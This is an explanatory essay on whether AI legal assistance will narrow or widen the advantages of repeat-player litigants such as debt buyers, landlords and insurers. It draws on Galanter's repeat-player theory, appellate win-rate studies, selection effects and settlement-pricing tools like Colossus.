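# Will AI legal assistance narrow or widen the advantages of well-resourced litigants?

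## The parties, the tools and the question

AI legal assistance is the use of software to find the law that governs a dispute, draft court papers, sort evidence and advise on the next move, work that people have long paid lawyers to do. Most current tools are generative AI built on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and write answers to requests in ordinary language. A tenant can ask such a program how to respond to an eviction suit, and the landlord's lawyer can use the same program to prepare the suit.

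Most of the research on the subject comes from the United States, where the two sides of a lawsuit often have very unequal means. A Los Angeles judge, writing in Engstrom and Engstrom's *Lessons from the Field* (2025), describes court calendars full of debt, eviction, foreclosure and child support cases in which a bank, landlord or government agency nearly always has a lawyer and the individual on the other side almost never does. A 2015 national survey that the judge cites found lawyers on both sides in only 24 percent of civil cases. People who conduct a case without a lawyer, known as pro se or self-represented litigants, have become steadily more common in state courts since the 1990s.

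People disagree about how cheap legal software will affect this imbalance. Chief Justice John Roberts has said that AI tools could "smooth out any mismatch between available resources and urgent needs" in the courts. The legal scholar Milan Markovic, in *Equal Justice & Generative AI* (2026), quotes Roberts as one of several "techno-optimists" and disagrees. Markovic expects AI to become an important source of help for poor people, but he also expects wealthy parties to use it against them, and he thinks that without reform it will entrench existing inequality.

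### Repeat players and one-shotters

Legal scholar Marc Galanter's 1974 paper *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* divides the parties who use courts into two groups. A repeat player, such as an insurance company, litigates the same kind of case many times. A one-shotter, such as a person hurt in a car accident, rarely goes to court. Repeat players usually have little at stake in any single case and enough money to plan for the long run, which Galanter gives as part of the reason they tend to win. A one-shotter's claim is often either very large compared with what the person owns or too small to be worth the cost of enforcing.

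The contrast is sharpest in debt collection. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2024), a nonprofit research and policy organisation, estimates that creditors filed 2 million debt suits in US courts in 2022, and perhaps as many as 4.7 million after allowing for gaps in court data. Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, firms that buy unpaid consumer debts from the original lenders and try to collect them. One of them, LVNV Funding, brought 23 percent of all debt suits filed in 2025 in the four states with usable data, according to Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). It filed nearly five times as many as in 2019. Fewer than 4 percent of people sued for debt have a lawyer. One defendant, a woman in Michigan, lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she did not know she owed.

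Large landlords have the same role in eviction cases. One apartment complex in the Memphis area, Greenbrook at Shelby Farms, filed against 420 households in 2025, an average of eight a week, according to the local news outlet MLK50's *These 100 Memphis apartment complexes filed for nearly 10,000 evictions in 2025* (2026). In the surrounding county, 91 percent of landlords and 5 percent of tenants had a lawyer, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Landlord and tenant eviction rep stats* (2023). The coalition's averages across the places it lists are 83 percent and 4 percent. These averages combine local studies, some done before the city in question began offering tenants free lawyers, so they give only a rough idea of the difference.

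Not every landlord is as large as Greenbrook. Grace Hartley's *Preliminary Analysis* (2026) covers 1.23 million eviction filings that Princeton University's Eviction Lab tracked in 2025. It found that 100 buildings produced more than half of the filings in Albuquerque and South Bend but only 15 percent in Atlanta. A small landlord's lawyer may still be a repeat player who appears before the same judge every week.

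In a criminal case the prosecutor's office is the repeat player, bringing the same charges before the same judges year after year. State prosecutors' offices reported 44 percent more staff in 2020 than in 1992, according to *Attorneys*, a page from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. The accused is typically a one-shotter, though Galanter treated the two types as ends of a scale and placed the professional criminal somewhere in between. He also noted that appearing in court often is not enough on its own. A homeless alcoholic who is arrested repeatedly knows the court well but gains almost nothing from that knowledge because he lacks the resources to use it.

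### The steps of a civil case

A civil case is a legal dispute between parties, not a criminal prosecution. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, a federal civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, pays a fee (or asks the court to waive it) and delivers a copy of the complaint to the defendant (called service). State courts, which hear most debt and eviction cases, follow broadly the same steps under their own rules.

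Some people with good claims never file them, so they do not appear in court records. A worker with a claim for unpaid wages, for example, may be unable to find a lawyer or may not know that the claim exists.

The defendant then has to respond by a deadline, with either a motion to dismiss or an answer. A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end the case because some legal principle bars it. An answer admits or denies each allegation and raises defenses. The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Civil Actions* gives the example of a defendant who argues that the plaintiff waited too long to sue. A defendant who files neither risks a default judgment, which is a ruling for the plaintiff because nobody contested the case.

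More people without lawyers lose at this step than at any later one. John Pollock writes in *Right to Counsel* (2026) that in most places over half of tenants do not respond to the eviction complaint or take part in the case. Pollock, who coordinates the coalition that campaigns for free lawyers in such cases, attributes this to confusion, despair and a sense of powerlessness. In debt cases, Pew's researchers point to more practical obstacles: formal requirements for an answer, filing fees, poor notice, and a plaintiff the defendant has never heard of because the debt has a new owner.

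A default judgment doesn't necessarily mean that the claim was sound. Some states require debt collectors to file proof of what they are owed, but Pew Charitable Trusts summarises research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggesting that judges there may not examine the documents thoroughly and may be granting claims without merit. The Los Angeles Superior Court is testing AI on this problem with two Stanford University centres. In preliminary evaluations, staff who reviewed debt claims with AI support made 53 percent fewer errors and took 33 percent less time than staff without it. Such a tool could protect defendants who never use AI or even open the court papers.

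If the defendant responds and the judge does not dismiss the case, the parties exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. Each can send the other written questions and demand information. A landlord's lawyer does this routinely, but a tenant may not know that she can ask for the landlord's repair records. Court self-help centres explain procedure and help people fill in forms, but they cannot close this gap. The Los Angeles judge notes that a court must stay neutral, so its staff may not recommend a strategy, draft discovery requests or challenge the other side's account of the facts.

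Either party can next ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no fact is genuinely in dispute. The parties can also settle at any time, even before the suit, as the National Women's Law Center's *Civil Litigation Process* explains. According to U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority of federal civil cases end by a judge's order or a settlement rather than a trial. Settlement is the second major point at which people without lawyers lose out. Pollock describes courts that send tenants into the hallway to talk to the landlord's lawyer before they have presented their case, and tenants who agree under pressure to whatever terms the lawyer proposes. A landlord's failure to make repairs can be a defense to eviction, but according to the studies Pollock cites, tenants who reach a judge cannot raise it successfully on their own.

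### Who helps people who cannot pay

The US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to a poor person accused of a serious crime and to almost nobody else. The Legal Services Corporation, the nonprofit that Congress set up to fund civil legal help, had Harris poll American adults about this in 2024. Its *More than Half of Americans Mistakenly Think They Have a Right* reported that more than half wrongly believed they had a right to a lawyer in every civil case.

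In criminal cases the help comes from public defenders, who are lawyers on government salaries, and from private lawyers whom the government pays case by case. They represented 82 percent of felony defendants in the 75 most populous counties in 1996 and about 66 percent of federal felony defendants in 1998, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Indigent Defense*. Those numbers are old, and the agency, which last ran its *Census of Public Defender Offices* in 2007, has only recently started another round. Still, they show that a typical felony defendant has a lawyer, and a prosecutor ordinarily cannot win a conviction by default. But the defendant's lawyer may not have enough time for the case.

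Civil legal aid comes mainly from independent nonprofit organisations whose staff advise and represent poor people without charge. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) funds 129 of them, with $540 million from Congress for fiscal year 2026. They closed more than 771,000 cases in 2025, of which 35.7 percent concerned housing, according to LSC's *New LSC report shows rise in cases involving domestic violence* (2026). A family of four must earn no more than $41,250 a year to qualify, and the organisations still turn away 49 percent of the eligible people who ask for help. LSC's *$2 billion needed to address low-income Americans' unmet civil legal needs* (2026) gives these limits and also reports that the White House proposed in April 2026 to end the grants.

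The most recent official figure for unmet need comes from the Legal Services Corporation. *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022) found that low-income Americans received no legal help or not enough for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. The corporation still quoted this figure in April 2026, but it is based on a survey of more than 5,000 adults that the research organisation NORC conducted in 2021. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the figure cannot reflect any effect of AI.

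The same survey suggests that a shortage of free lawyers doesn't fully explain why people go without legal help. Low-income people sought legal help for only 25 percent of the problems that affected them substantially, and nearly half of those who did not seek it mentioned cost. But people with incomes at least four times the poverty level, who could pay, sought help for only 32 percent of theirs. Many people may not have seen their problems as legal ones. A free chatbot available at any hour might reach some of them even if more legal aid funding alone might not.

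People above the income limit can get little free legal help of any kind. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026) puts 52 percent of US adults in the middle class and concludes that they would almost certainly not get a free lawyer. The main exception is in eviction cases, where 26 jurisdictions, including five states, have passed laws that give tenants a right to a lawyer. Some of these laws cover only tenants below a certain income.

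### Three kinds of AI tool

**General chatbots**, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are free or cheap and were not built specifically for law. They can explain a court procedure, put a legal notice into plain language, draft an answer and list the next steps. Maya Markovich, who heads a trade association for justice technology, writes in *Scaling Justice* (2026) that the best of them now routinely outperform legal chatbots that organisations built at great expense a year or two earlier, at least on the basic questions that self-represented people ask. General chatbots are known to fabricate citations to cases or quotations that do not exist. Markovich reports that in limited testing the errors were more often misunderstandings or overgeneralisations, which a reviewer may find easier to catch, though the person asking often has no reviewer.

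**Paid legal research products** come from companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw (and whose institute published Markovich's article). They typically use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches cases and statutes from the company's database and the model writes an answer based on them, with links that a lawyer can check. Holli Sargeant's review of the British evidence, *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), concludes that models built for law are more reliable on UK legal tasks than general-purpose ones. Markovich's comparison concerns simple legal information and older chatbots, so the two findings do not flatly contradict each other. Sargeant also warns that the tools researchers study are increasingly not the ones people use.

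**Private systems** work much like the research products, but they search a firm's or company's own records, such as past briefs, settlement amounts, expert reports and notes on individual judges. An insurer that has defended thousands of similar injury claims can ask what claims like the present one settled for, and before which judge. The injured person cannot buy that answer, because the records belong to the insurer.

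A large repeat player can use all of these at once. A one-shotter usually has the chatbot, and a legal aid lawyer may have a chatbot and perhaps a research subscription. It is harder to establish how much the difference matters in court. Sargeant found no study that examined what happened to individuals whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system.

### The entry gap, the work-quality gap and the outcome gap

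"Advantage" can refer to three gaps between well-resourced and poorly resourced parties, and AI may narrow some while widening others. The entry gap is the difference in how often they file, answer or defend a case at all. The work-quality gap is the difference in the quality of their research, drafting and evidence. The outcome gap is the difference in their results in comparable cases.

Suppose a landlord company files 100 eviction cases in a year, always with a lawyer, and both sides then start using AI. The figures below are invented.

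| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who respond | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| **Entry gap** (landlord always appears) | 60 points | 30 points |
| Quality of landlord's papers, out of 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Quality of tenants' papers, out of 100 | 30 | 40 |
| **Work-quality gap** | 40 points | 50 points |
| Cases the landlord wins | 90 | 86 |
| Cases the tenants win | 10 | 14 |
| **Outcome gap** | 80 points | 72 points |

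Here the entry gap halves while the work-quality gap widens. The tenants' papers improve, but the landlord's improve twice as much. The outcome gap shrinks a little because many more tenants respond, but it could as easily have grown. If only 7 of the 70 tenants who responded had won, the landlord would have won 93 cases and the outcome gap would have risen to 86 points, with the upper rows of the table unchanged.

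In the same example, before AI, 10 of the 40 tenants who responded won, a rate of 25 percent; afterwards 14 of 70 did, a rate of 20 percent. A researcher who looked only at contested cases would conclude that AI had hurt tenants, even though four more of them kept their homes. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises because the cases that reach a contested judgment are not a random sample of all disputes.

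Tenants as a group cannot win a larger share of their cases and also fall further behind landlords on that measure, because one side's win is the other's loss. But they can gain money or time and still fall further behind on those measures. AI might save each tenant a day off work and save the landlord several hundred dollars in fees on every case it files. Two groups on the same side of comparable cases can also both gain while the gap between them grows. If poor tenants' success rate rises from 10 to 14 percent while that of better-off tenants rises from 40 to 55 percent, the gap grows from 30 to 41 percentage points. Markovich expects something like this where people get the tools without guidance, because the benefits go to those who are better able to interpret an answer and act on it.

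Markovic warns that wealthy parties will bring more cases by using AI against people in situations where hiring a lawyer is currently impractical. If cheaper paperwork led the landlord in the example to file 200 cases a year instead of 100, and tenants responded and won at the improved rates, 28 tenants would win and 172 would lose, up from 90 losses before.

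## Why repeat players win more often

Most research on who wins in court goes back to Galanter's 1974 article. Galanter asked why a legal system that applies the same rules to everyone still tends to favour the same kinds of parties, and looked for the answer in what each party can do before and during a lawsuit. He drew on scattered earlier studies and warned that his conclusions were speculative. Researchers have since tested them many times.

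### Nine advantages

A repeat player often shapes a dispute before it begins. A landlord that has often sued over unpaid rent knows what a judge will want to see, so it writes the lease, requires a security deposit and keeps records to match. It also has lawyers or staff who know the subject, and each new case costs little to start because the forms and arguments already exist. Insurance companies save more money by having claims adjusters, who are not lawyers, negotiate routine settlements, while an accident victim has no comparable help at that price.

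Regular users of a court also get to know the people who run it. Galanter quotes Jacob's 1969 study of creditors in a small claims court, where the clerk gave the biggest creditors their own days on the calendar. This kept his workload even and let a large creditor deal with many debtors in one visit. Jacob saw no other sign of favouritism, but he thought the clerk was more willing to believe the creditor's account than the debtor's because he knew the creditor and had never met the debtor.

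An insurer that threatens to go to trial will be negotiating with other claimants next month. It has a reputation to protect, so its threat is easier to believe. A one-shotter has no such reputation, so her threats are less credible. Galanter noted, however, that a person who will never face the insurer again need not fear reprisals, and may be able to frighten it by seeming ready to spend everything on the case.

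A repeat player can also spread its risk across many cases. Suppose a claimant has an even chance of winning $100,000 from an insurer at trial. She may accept $35,000 because she cannot risk getting nothing. An insurer with 1,000 such claims expects to pay about $50 million if it tries them all, and no single verdict matters much to it. If every claimant accepts $35,000, the insurer saves $15 million plus the cost of the trials. These numbers are invented, but early studies of car accident claims that Galanter cites found a similar pattern. Insurers overpaid small claims, which were expensive to fight, and underpaid large ones, where claimants gave up money to avoid delay and risk.

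A party that expects to be back in court cares about the rules as well as the money. It can lobby for better rules, and it can shape precedent by settling the cases it might lose and fighting the ones it will probably win. A one-shotter, such as a tenant, usually takes the money because she has no stake in the next tenant's case. Galanter takes an example from Macaulay's 1966 study of car manufacturers whose dealers sued them under a federal law requiring good faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling that would apply to its other dealers. It could settle any case whose facts favoured the dealer, so the courts mostly saw the rest.

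In 1999 the legal scholar Catherine Albiston made a similar argument about employers, based on early suits under the Family and Medical Leave Act, the 1993 law that entitles many American workers to unpaid leave. Employers could settle the claims they were likely to lose, so a larger share of the published rulings came from cases that employers won. Settling may have been good for the worker involved, but it left later workers' lawyers with fewer favourable precedents to cite.

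The remaining advantages concern what happens after a rule changes. Many rules have little effect because nobody enforces them. An experienced party can tell which ones will matter and give way on the rest, and it has the money to make sure the rules it likes take effect.

The nine advantages come from four sources: money to spend on a case, data from past disputes, scale from having many similar cases, and relationships with other people in the courts. Galanter did not group them this way, and several depend on more than one source.

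| Advantage | Main source | What a one-shotter lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping the dispute in advance | Data | Records of how similar disputes ended |
| Expertise and low start-up costs | Scale, money | Other cases over which to spread the cost of preparation |
| Informal relations with court staff | Relationships | Regular appearances before the same clerk |
| Bargaining reputation | Relationships, scale | A history of carrying out threats |
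| Playing the odds | Scale, money | Enough cases, or enough savings, to absorb a loss |
| Lobbying for better rules | Money | A reason to pay for a law she may never use again |
| Litigating for better rules | Scale, data | A stake in the next case |
| Knowing which rules will matter | Data | Experience of how courts apply new rules |
| Making useful rules take effect | Money | Funds to watch the opponent and sue again |

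Software that drafts a competent answer to a lawsuit can replace some of the expertise listed in the second row, but a tenant who uses it still doesn't have 400 other cases or know the clerk.

### Lawyers, courts and rules

Galanter thought that hiring a lawyer only partly turns a one-shotter into a repeat player, even though lawyers appear in court often. People with lawyers do better than people without them, but a company buys legal services steadily, in bulk and at higher rates, so it gets better record-keeping and more preventive advice. Lawyers who serve one-shotters must keep finding new clients, and low fees push them to process cases in volume. They may also depend more on the goodwill of prosecutors, insurers or the people who refer clients to them than on a client they will never see again.

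Under professional ethics rules, an insurer's lawyer may give up one case to protect the company's position in others, but a lawyer for injured people may not give up one client's case to help another, because each client is entitled to the lawyer's full effort. Specialist lawyers can offer injured people expertise and a credible threat of trial, but they cannot write the contract in advance or sacrifice some clients' cases to help others. This layer of advantage depends mainly on money and partly on relationships.

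Galanter described American courts as passive and overloaded. They wait for someone to bring a claim and then leave each side to gather its own evidence, which favors the side with more information and money. Overload causes delay, which lowers the value of a claim and raises the cost of pursuing it. Overload also encourages judges and clerks to clear cases through settlement and routine processing. Delay protects whichever side already holds the money, and repeat players can usually arrange to be that side.

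A 1973 study of Detroit's landlord-tenant court by Mosier and Soble shows how a neutral procedure can favor landlords in practice. Judges ordinarily did not question landlords about their claims or explain possible defenses to tenants without lawyers. Clerks helped landlords fill in their forms. The court waited about 45 minutes for late landlords before dismissing their cases, but it gave late tenants no such allowance until the researchers asked why.

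The last advantage comes from the rules themselves. Established businesses have had time to arrange their operations around existing rules, and they have the means to get a rule changed when it no longer suits them. Other people tend to live with outdated rules for longer. Complicated rules also favor the side that can pay for more legal work. Galanter did not claim, however, that legislators write every rule for the rich.

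### Which reforms Galanter thought would help

Galanter thought better rules alone would change little. Detroit tenants had recently gained new defenses, including one for cases where the landlord had broken its own obligations. Landlords still got everything they asked for in 97 percent of cases, and tenants raised the new defenses in only 3 percent. Mosier and Soble believed many of the other tenants had valid defenses they never raised.

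More courts would help somewhat, since people would no longer settle for less money to avoid a long wait. Courts that investigated cases themselves would do more, because the parties' skill would matter less. Galanter cites California's Industrial Accident Commission, which in its early years told injured workers about their rights, filed their applications and checked their medical records. Workers received benefits at almost no cost. He expected lawyers to resist such courts, and noted that agencies like the commission tend to become more passive over time.

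More free legal help would bring more cases and more wins for poor people. Enough of it could also change how their opponents behave. A lawyer at Mobilization for Youth, a New York antipoverty organisation, explained that a welfare department could buy off a single client without changing its practice, but a thousand cases would force it to change.

Galanter placed most hope in organising one-shotters into groups that could act as repeat players, such as tenant unions or civil rights organisations. A class action, in which many people with the same complaint sue together, has a similar effect because it makes the case too large for a company to treat as one gamble among many. Galanter wrote that good rules were fairly plentiful but that "parties capable of pursuing long-range strategies are the rarest". He also recognised that some groups are too large or scattered to organise.

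A chatbot that helps each tenant separately most resembles the legal-services reform. It could bring far more tenants into court, but if they never act together, the landlord will still face them one at a time.

### Tests in state and federal courts

Early studies of trial courts supported the theory. Farole's *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* reports that in these studies governments won more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals. The largest later studies examine appeal courts, whose written opinions give researchers a consistent record over many decades.

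In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987) sampled 5,904 decisions by the supreme courts of 16 states, from every fifth year between 1870 and 1970. Because opinions seldom reveal how rich a party is, they sorted parties by type and assumed, for example, that a company has more resources than an individual.

They also had to allow for appeal courts usually leaving the lower court's decision in place, as these did in about 60 percent of cases. A party that often appeals will therefore lose often, however strong it is. So they measured each type of party's net advantage, which is its success rate when it appeals minus its opponents' success rate when they appeal against it. City and state governments won 48.2 percent of their appeals and their opponents won 36.4 percent of theirs, giving the governments a net advantage of 11.8 percentage points.

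Stronger parties in general had a smaller advantage. When unequal parties met, the stronger side won 42.0 percent of its appeals and the weaker side won 36.8 percent, a difference of 5.2 points. The advantage was larger when the two sides' roles were clear. Creditors had a net advantage of 9.4 points over debtors in 610 appeals, and landlords had a net advantage of 19.2 points over tenants, though in only 94 appeals.

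In private disputes the stronger side's advantage shrank from 6.3 points before 1900 to 1.8 points after 1940. Governments did better over time, winning 47 percent of criminal appeals in the late nineteenth century and 68 percent between 1940 and 1970. Wheeler and colleagues thought more professional government lawyers might be part of the reason.

Better counsel seems to explain some of the gap between stronger and weaker parties. Weaker parties won 43.9 percent of their appeals when they had a law firm and the stronger side had a lawyer practising alone, but only 30.9 percent when the representation was reversed. When both sides had firms, the stronger party still had a net advantage of 5.4 points. The type of office is, however, a crude measure of how good a lawyer is.

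The gap is much larger in the federal courts of appeals. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) used a random sample of published decisions from 1925 to 1988. The federal government won 51.3 percent of its appeals, and its opponents won 25.7 percent of their appeals against it, for a net advantage of 25.6 points. Individuals had a net disadvantage of 12.6 points. In cases against individuals, businesses had an advantage of 6.3 points and the federal government had one of 34.5 points.

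To check that their categories made sense, Songer and colleagues looked up the earlier appearances of parties in a small sample of 1988 cases. None of the individuals in 30 cases had been before these courts in the previous five years, while 24 of 50 businesses had. Businesses had a net advantage over individuals in every period except 1961 to 1969, when individuals had a net advantage of 6.4 points.

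The judges' politics or the many weak appeals that convicted defendants bring could have produced some of these results. The researchers therefore ran a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors. They ranked parties from individual to business to state government to federal government. They found that, after accounting for criminal cases and the judges' party, each step up the ranking raised the odds of a successful appeal by about 39 percent. When the match between the judges' party and the direction of the lower court's ruling favoured the appellant, the odds rose by about 61 percent.

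None of this shows whether repeat players win because of their money or their experience. Epp, in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, points out that Galanter's article contains two very different ideas, that rich parties win and that frequent parties win. The federal government is rich and constantly in court, so its success fits either one. Szmer, Songer and colleagues, in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, came closer to an answer by combining case data with interviews of more than 60 federal appeals judges. They found that repeat players hire better lawyers, who contribute independently to their success. Money can buy better lawyers, and this is where cheap legal software could plausibly help the repeat players' opponents.

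### Courts where the pattern is weak or reversed

Songer and colleagues also collected results from other countries and from the US Supreme Court. The figures below are net advantages in percentage points.

| | US state supreme courts, 1870–1970 | US federal appeals, 1925–1988 | Canadian Supreme Court | US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 | Philippine Supreme Court, 1961–1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | n/a | +25.6 | +20.4 | +35.9 | −10.8 (all levels of government) |
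| Big business | +6.4 | not separated | +15.0 | −19.3 | n/a |
| Business | +3.1 | −2.8 | −5.9 | −11.9 | about −9 |
| Individuals | −1.5 | −12.6 | −9.6 | −17.4 | +13.7 |

Results from Canada fit the theory well, as do those from the English Court of Appeal, where Atkins (1991) found that governments had a 25-point advantage over companies and companies had a 14-point advantage over individuals. Preliminary studies of the highest courts in India and South Africa found a similar ranking.

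The US Supreme Court fits this pattern less well. The federal government did best there, but big business scored lower than individuals. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* (Sheehan et al., 1992) found that poor individuals even had a net advantage over state governments when they met. Results depended more on the justices' politics, with poor people doing better before liberal courts and businesses before conservative ones. One possible reason is that the Court chooses most of its cases, and parties who get that far often have good lawyers, whatever their means.

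Haynie (1994) found the order reversed in the Philippines, and suggested that courts in developing countries may support redistribution to strengthen their own legitimacy, which can outweigh a rich party's experience. In the United States, Brace and Hall examined all 6,750 cases that state supreme courts decided in 1996 in *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts*. They found that a court's context also strongly affects how much of its docket goes to disputes between unequal parties and who wins them.

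These exceptions all come from top courts, which hear few cases. Debt and eviction suits mostly end in trial courts, often by default, and none of the trial-court studies described here found a comparable exception to the repeat-player advantage.

### Why a raw win rate cannot measure advantage

The selection effect affects every figure above, because someone chose to file each case and not settle it, and in most, someone also chose to appeal. In a 1984 article, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that these choices can hide almost everything a researcher wants to learn from a win rate.

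Suppose an insurer faces 1,000 injury claims in a year. It would clearly win 700 of them and clearly lose 200, and the other 100 could go either way. Neither side wants to pay for a trial whose result it can foresee, so the claimants drop the 700 and the insurer pays the 200. Only the 100 close cases reach trial, where claimants win half. Now suppose the legislature changes the law in the claimants' favour.

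| | Old law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the insurer would clearly win | 700 | 300 |
| Claims the insurer would clearly lose | 200 | 600 |
| Close claims, which go to trial | 100 | 100 |
| Claimants who win at trial | 50 | 50 |
| **Win rate at trial** | **50%** | **50%** |
| Claimants who receive money | 250 | 650 |

The number of claimants who receive money more than doubles, and the win rate at trial does not move.

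The example assumes that both sides have the same information and the same amount at stake, but repeat players usually have more of both. Suppose that under the old law, the insurer knows its files well enough to identify 30 of the 50 trials it would lose, and it settles those to avoid setting unfavorable precedents. Claimants then win 20 of the remaining 70 trials, or 29 percent. Just as many claimants receive money as before, but later claimants are worse off because their lawyers will find 50 rulings for the insurer and only 20 against it.

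Economists still disagree about how strong Priest and Klein's prediction was. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee distinguish two readings. The stronger is that the win rate approaches 50 percent as both sides get better at predicting the result. The weaker is that the win rate among tried cases is closer to 50 percent than it would be if every dispute went to trial. Steven Shavell argued in 1996 that any win rate is possible, for example when one side knows something about the case that the other does not.

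The decision to sue creates a similar distortion. In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, Eisenberg and Farber assumed that the burden of litigating, financial or otherwise, varies more among individuals than among corporations. Individuals who find it easy to sue will pursue claims that a company would drop. The model predicts that suits by individuals will go to trial more often and succeed less often, and data on more than 200,000 federal civil suits were generally consistent with this. Individual plaintiffs can therefore have a lower win rate even in a court that treats everyone equally.

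Net advantage corrects for how often a party appeals, but not for how carefully it chooses which cases to appeal. According to figures that Galanter cites, the US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, approved an appeal there in only one-tenth of the cases the government had lost and could appeal. The government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. A government that appeals only its best cases will win a larger share of them even if its lawyers are no better than anyone else's. Being able to choose is a real advantage, but it arises before the judges consider the case, and its effect on the win rate can't be separated from the effects of good advocacy or biased judges.

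Researchers could avoid much of the problem by comparing similar disputes from the start, including those that settled or never reached a court. They can also give legal help to some people at random and compare everyone's results.

### The fall in federal plaintiffs' win rate

The same caution applies to the widely discussed fall in plaintiffs' win rate in federal trial courts, from about 70 percent of adjudicated civil cases in 1985 to about 40 percent in later years. Adjudicated cases here are those that ended with a court decision for one side, with or without a trial, so settlements do not count. The rate fell steeply until 1995, then much more slowly and with more fluctuation.

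Judges may have become harder for plaintiffs to persuade. In 1986 the Supreme Court decided three cases that made it easier for defendants to win summary judgment. But Priest and Klein's argument implies that lawyers would learn the new standard, drop the claims that no longer had a chance and settle others for less, so plaintiffs' win rate would recover. The new standard would therefore explain a decade-long fall only if lawyers were very slow to learn it.

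A change in the kinds of cases would be enough to lower plaintiffs' win rate. Suppose that in the first year half of all adjudicated federal cases were debt claims that plaintiffs always won, and that plaintiffs won 40 percent of the rest. Their overall win rate would be 70 percent. If the debt claims then went to state courts, the federal rate would drop to 40 percent, although no plaintiff's chances had changed. Defendants could also have begun settling more of the strong claims, which would leave weaker ones for judges to decide.

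The trend also doesn't measure the gap between repeat players and one-shotters. A federal plaintiff may be an injured worker, a bank or the US government, so a lower win rate for plaintiffs could mean that banks are losing to borrowers. The steep part of the fall came decades before generative AI. If the rate moves again now that litigants have chatbots, researchers will have to rule out changes in who sues and who settles before attributing the change to the software.

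## What theory predicts when legal work gets cheaper for both sides

The optimistic prediction starts with people who now have no legal help. Chief Justice Roberts gives the example of bankruptcy in his 2023 year-end report (excerpted in Above the Law, 2024). Only a federal judge can discharge a person's debts, so someone who cannot afford a lawyer must still go to federal court. An AI tool can tell her which forms she needs, how to fill them in and where to take them. Roberts also wrote that "any use of AI requires caution and humility", and his report came out days after invented citations had turned up in a case involving Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen (Fortune, 2024).

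The economic reasoning is that legal help is most useful to people who have the least of it. A bank's lawyer already writes competent filings, so better software improves them only slightly, but a defendant who would have filed nothing can now file an answer. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, report that more than 70 percent of people sued for debt lose by default, although many of the suits have no merit and responding is not complicated.

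Cheaper legal work could also let more people afford lawyers. In a 2017 survey of small law firms that Curl and colleagues cite, lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. Clients paid $260 an hour on average, but the lawyers in effect received $25 to $40, because they spent the rest of the day finding clients and chasing bills. Software that took over those chores would let them charge less. Engstrom and Gelbach (2020) add in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism* that some claims now too small to interest a lawyer would become worth taking.

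State laws against practicing law without a license may limit access to cheaper legal help. New York has a check-box form for answering debt suits, but it asks defendants whether they want to invoke "laches", a defense that the plaintiff waited unreasonably long to sue. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and sued to stop the state from treating them as unlicensed lawyers. A federal judge granted an injunction, but an appeals court threw it out because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. Curl and colleagues think the legal status of AI tools is just as unclear, which could discourage nonprofits from offering them.

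### Tools that only one side can build

Engstrom and Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, agree that some tools will help both sides. They expect the most powerful ones to stay with repeat players for some years, because those tools need confidential records of past settlements and staff who know how to use them.

Their main example, Colossus, is much older than generative AI. Most large American car insurers have used it to price injury claims, and Allstate adopted it in the 1990s. Adjusters used to multiply the medical bills by two or three, then adjust the result based on experience. With Colossus, an adjuster enters the injury, the treatment, who was at fault and the name of the claimant's lawyer, and the program returns a settlement range. At some insurers, she needs a supervisor's permission to settle outside that range.

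The consulting firm McKinsey found that Allstate's payments on claims priced this way fell by about 20 percent. Part of the drop may have come from the software catching exaggerated claims. But a former Allstate manager testified that the company told her to leave settlements above $50,000 and jury awards out of the Kentucky database. Regulators who investigated Allstate found no systemic underpayment, though in 2010 the company agreed to pay $10 million and change its procedures. Claimants' lawyers can't determine for themselves whether Allstate underpaid because they have no comparable data. They can seldom threaten a trial either, because the median jury award in a car accident case was $17,000 in 2005, which would earn the lawyer about $5,500.

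Walmart went further with the law firm Ogletree Deakins and the software company LegalMation. Their system drafts answers and discovery papers in employment and slip-and-fall suits, which LegalMation says cuts six to eight hours of lawyers' work to less than one. It also predicts how a case will end and what fighting it will cost. Good predictions make it easier for a company to do what Galanter described, settling the cases it would lose and fighting the rest. Engstrom and Engstrom call the result the "litigation of losers". This strategy can also lower damages, because judges who check an award against past awards for similar injuries find lower figures to compare it with.

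The evidence on Walmart comes largely from the companies and from press reports, so it is thinner than the evidence on Colossus. It also dates from before chatbots became widespread. A plaintiff can now get drafting help much like LegalMation's for little or no money, but can't get Walmart's settlement records.

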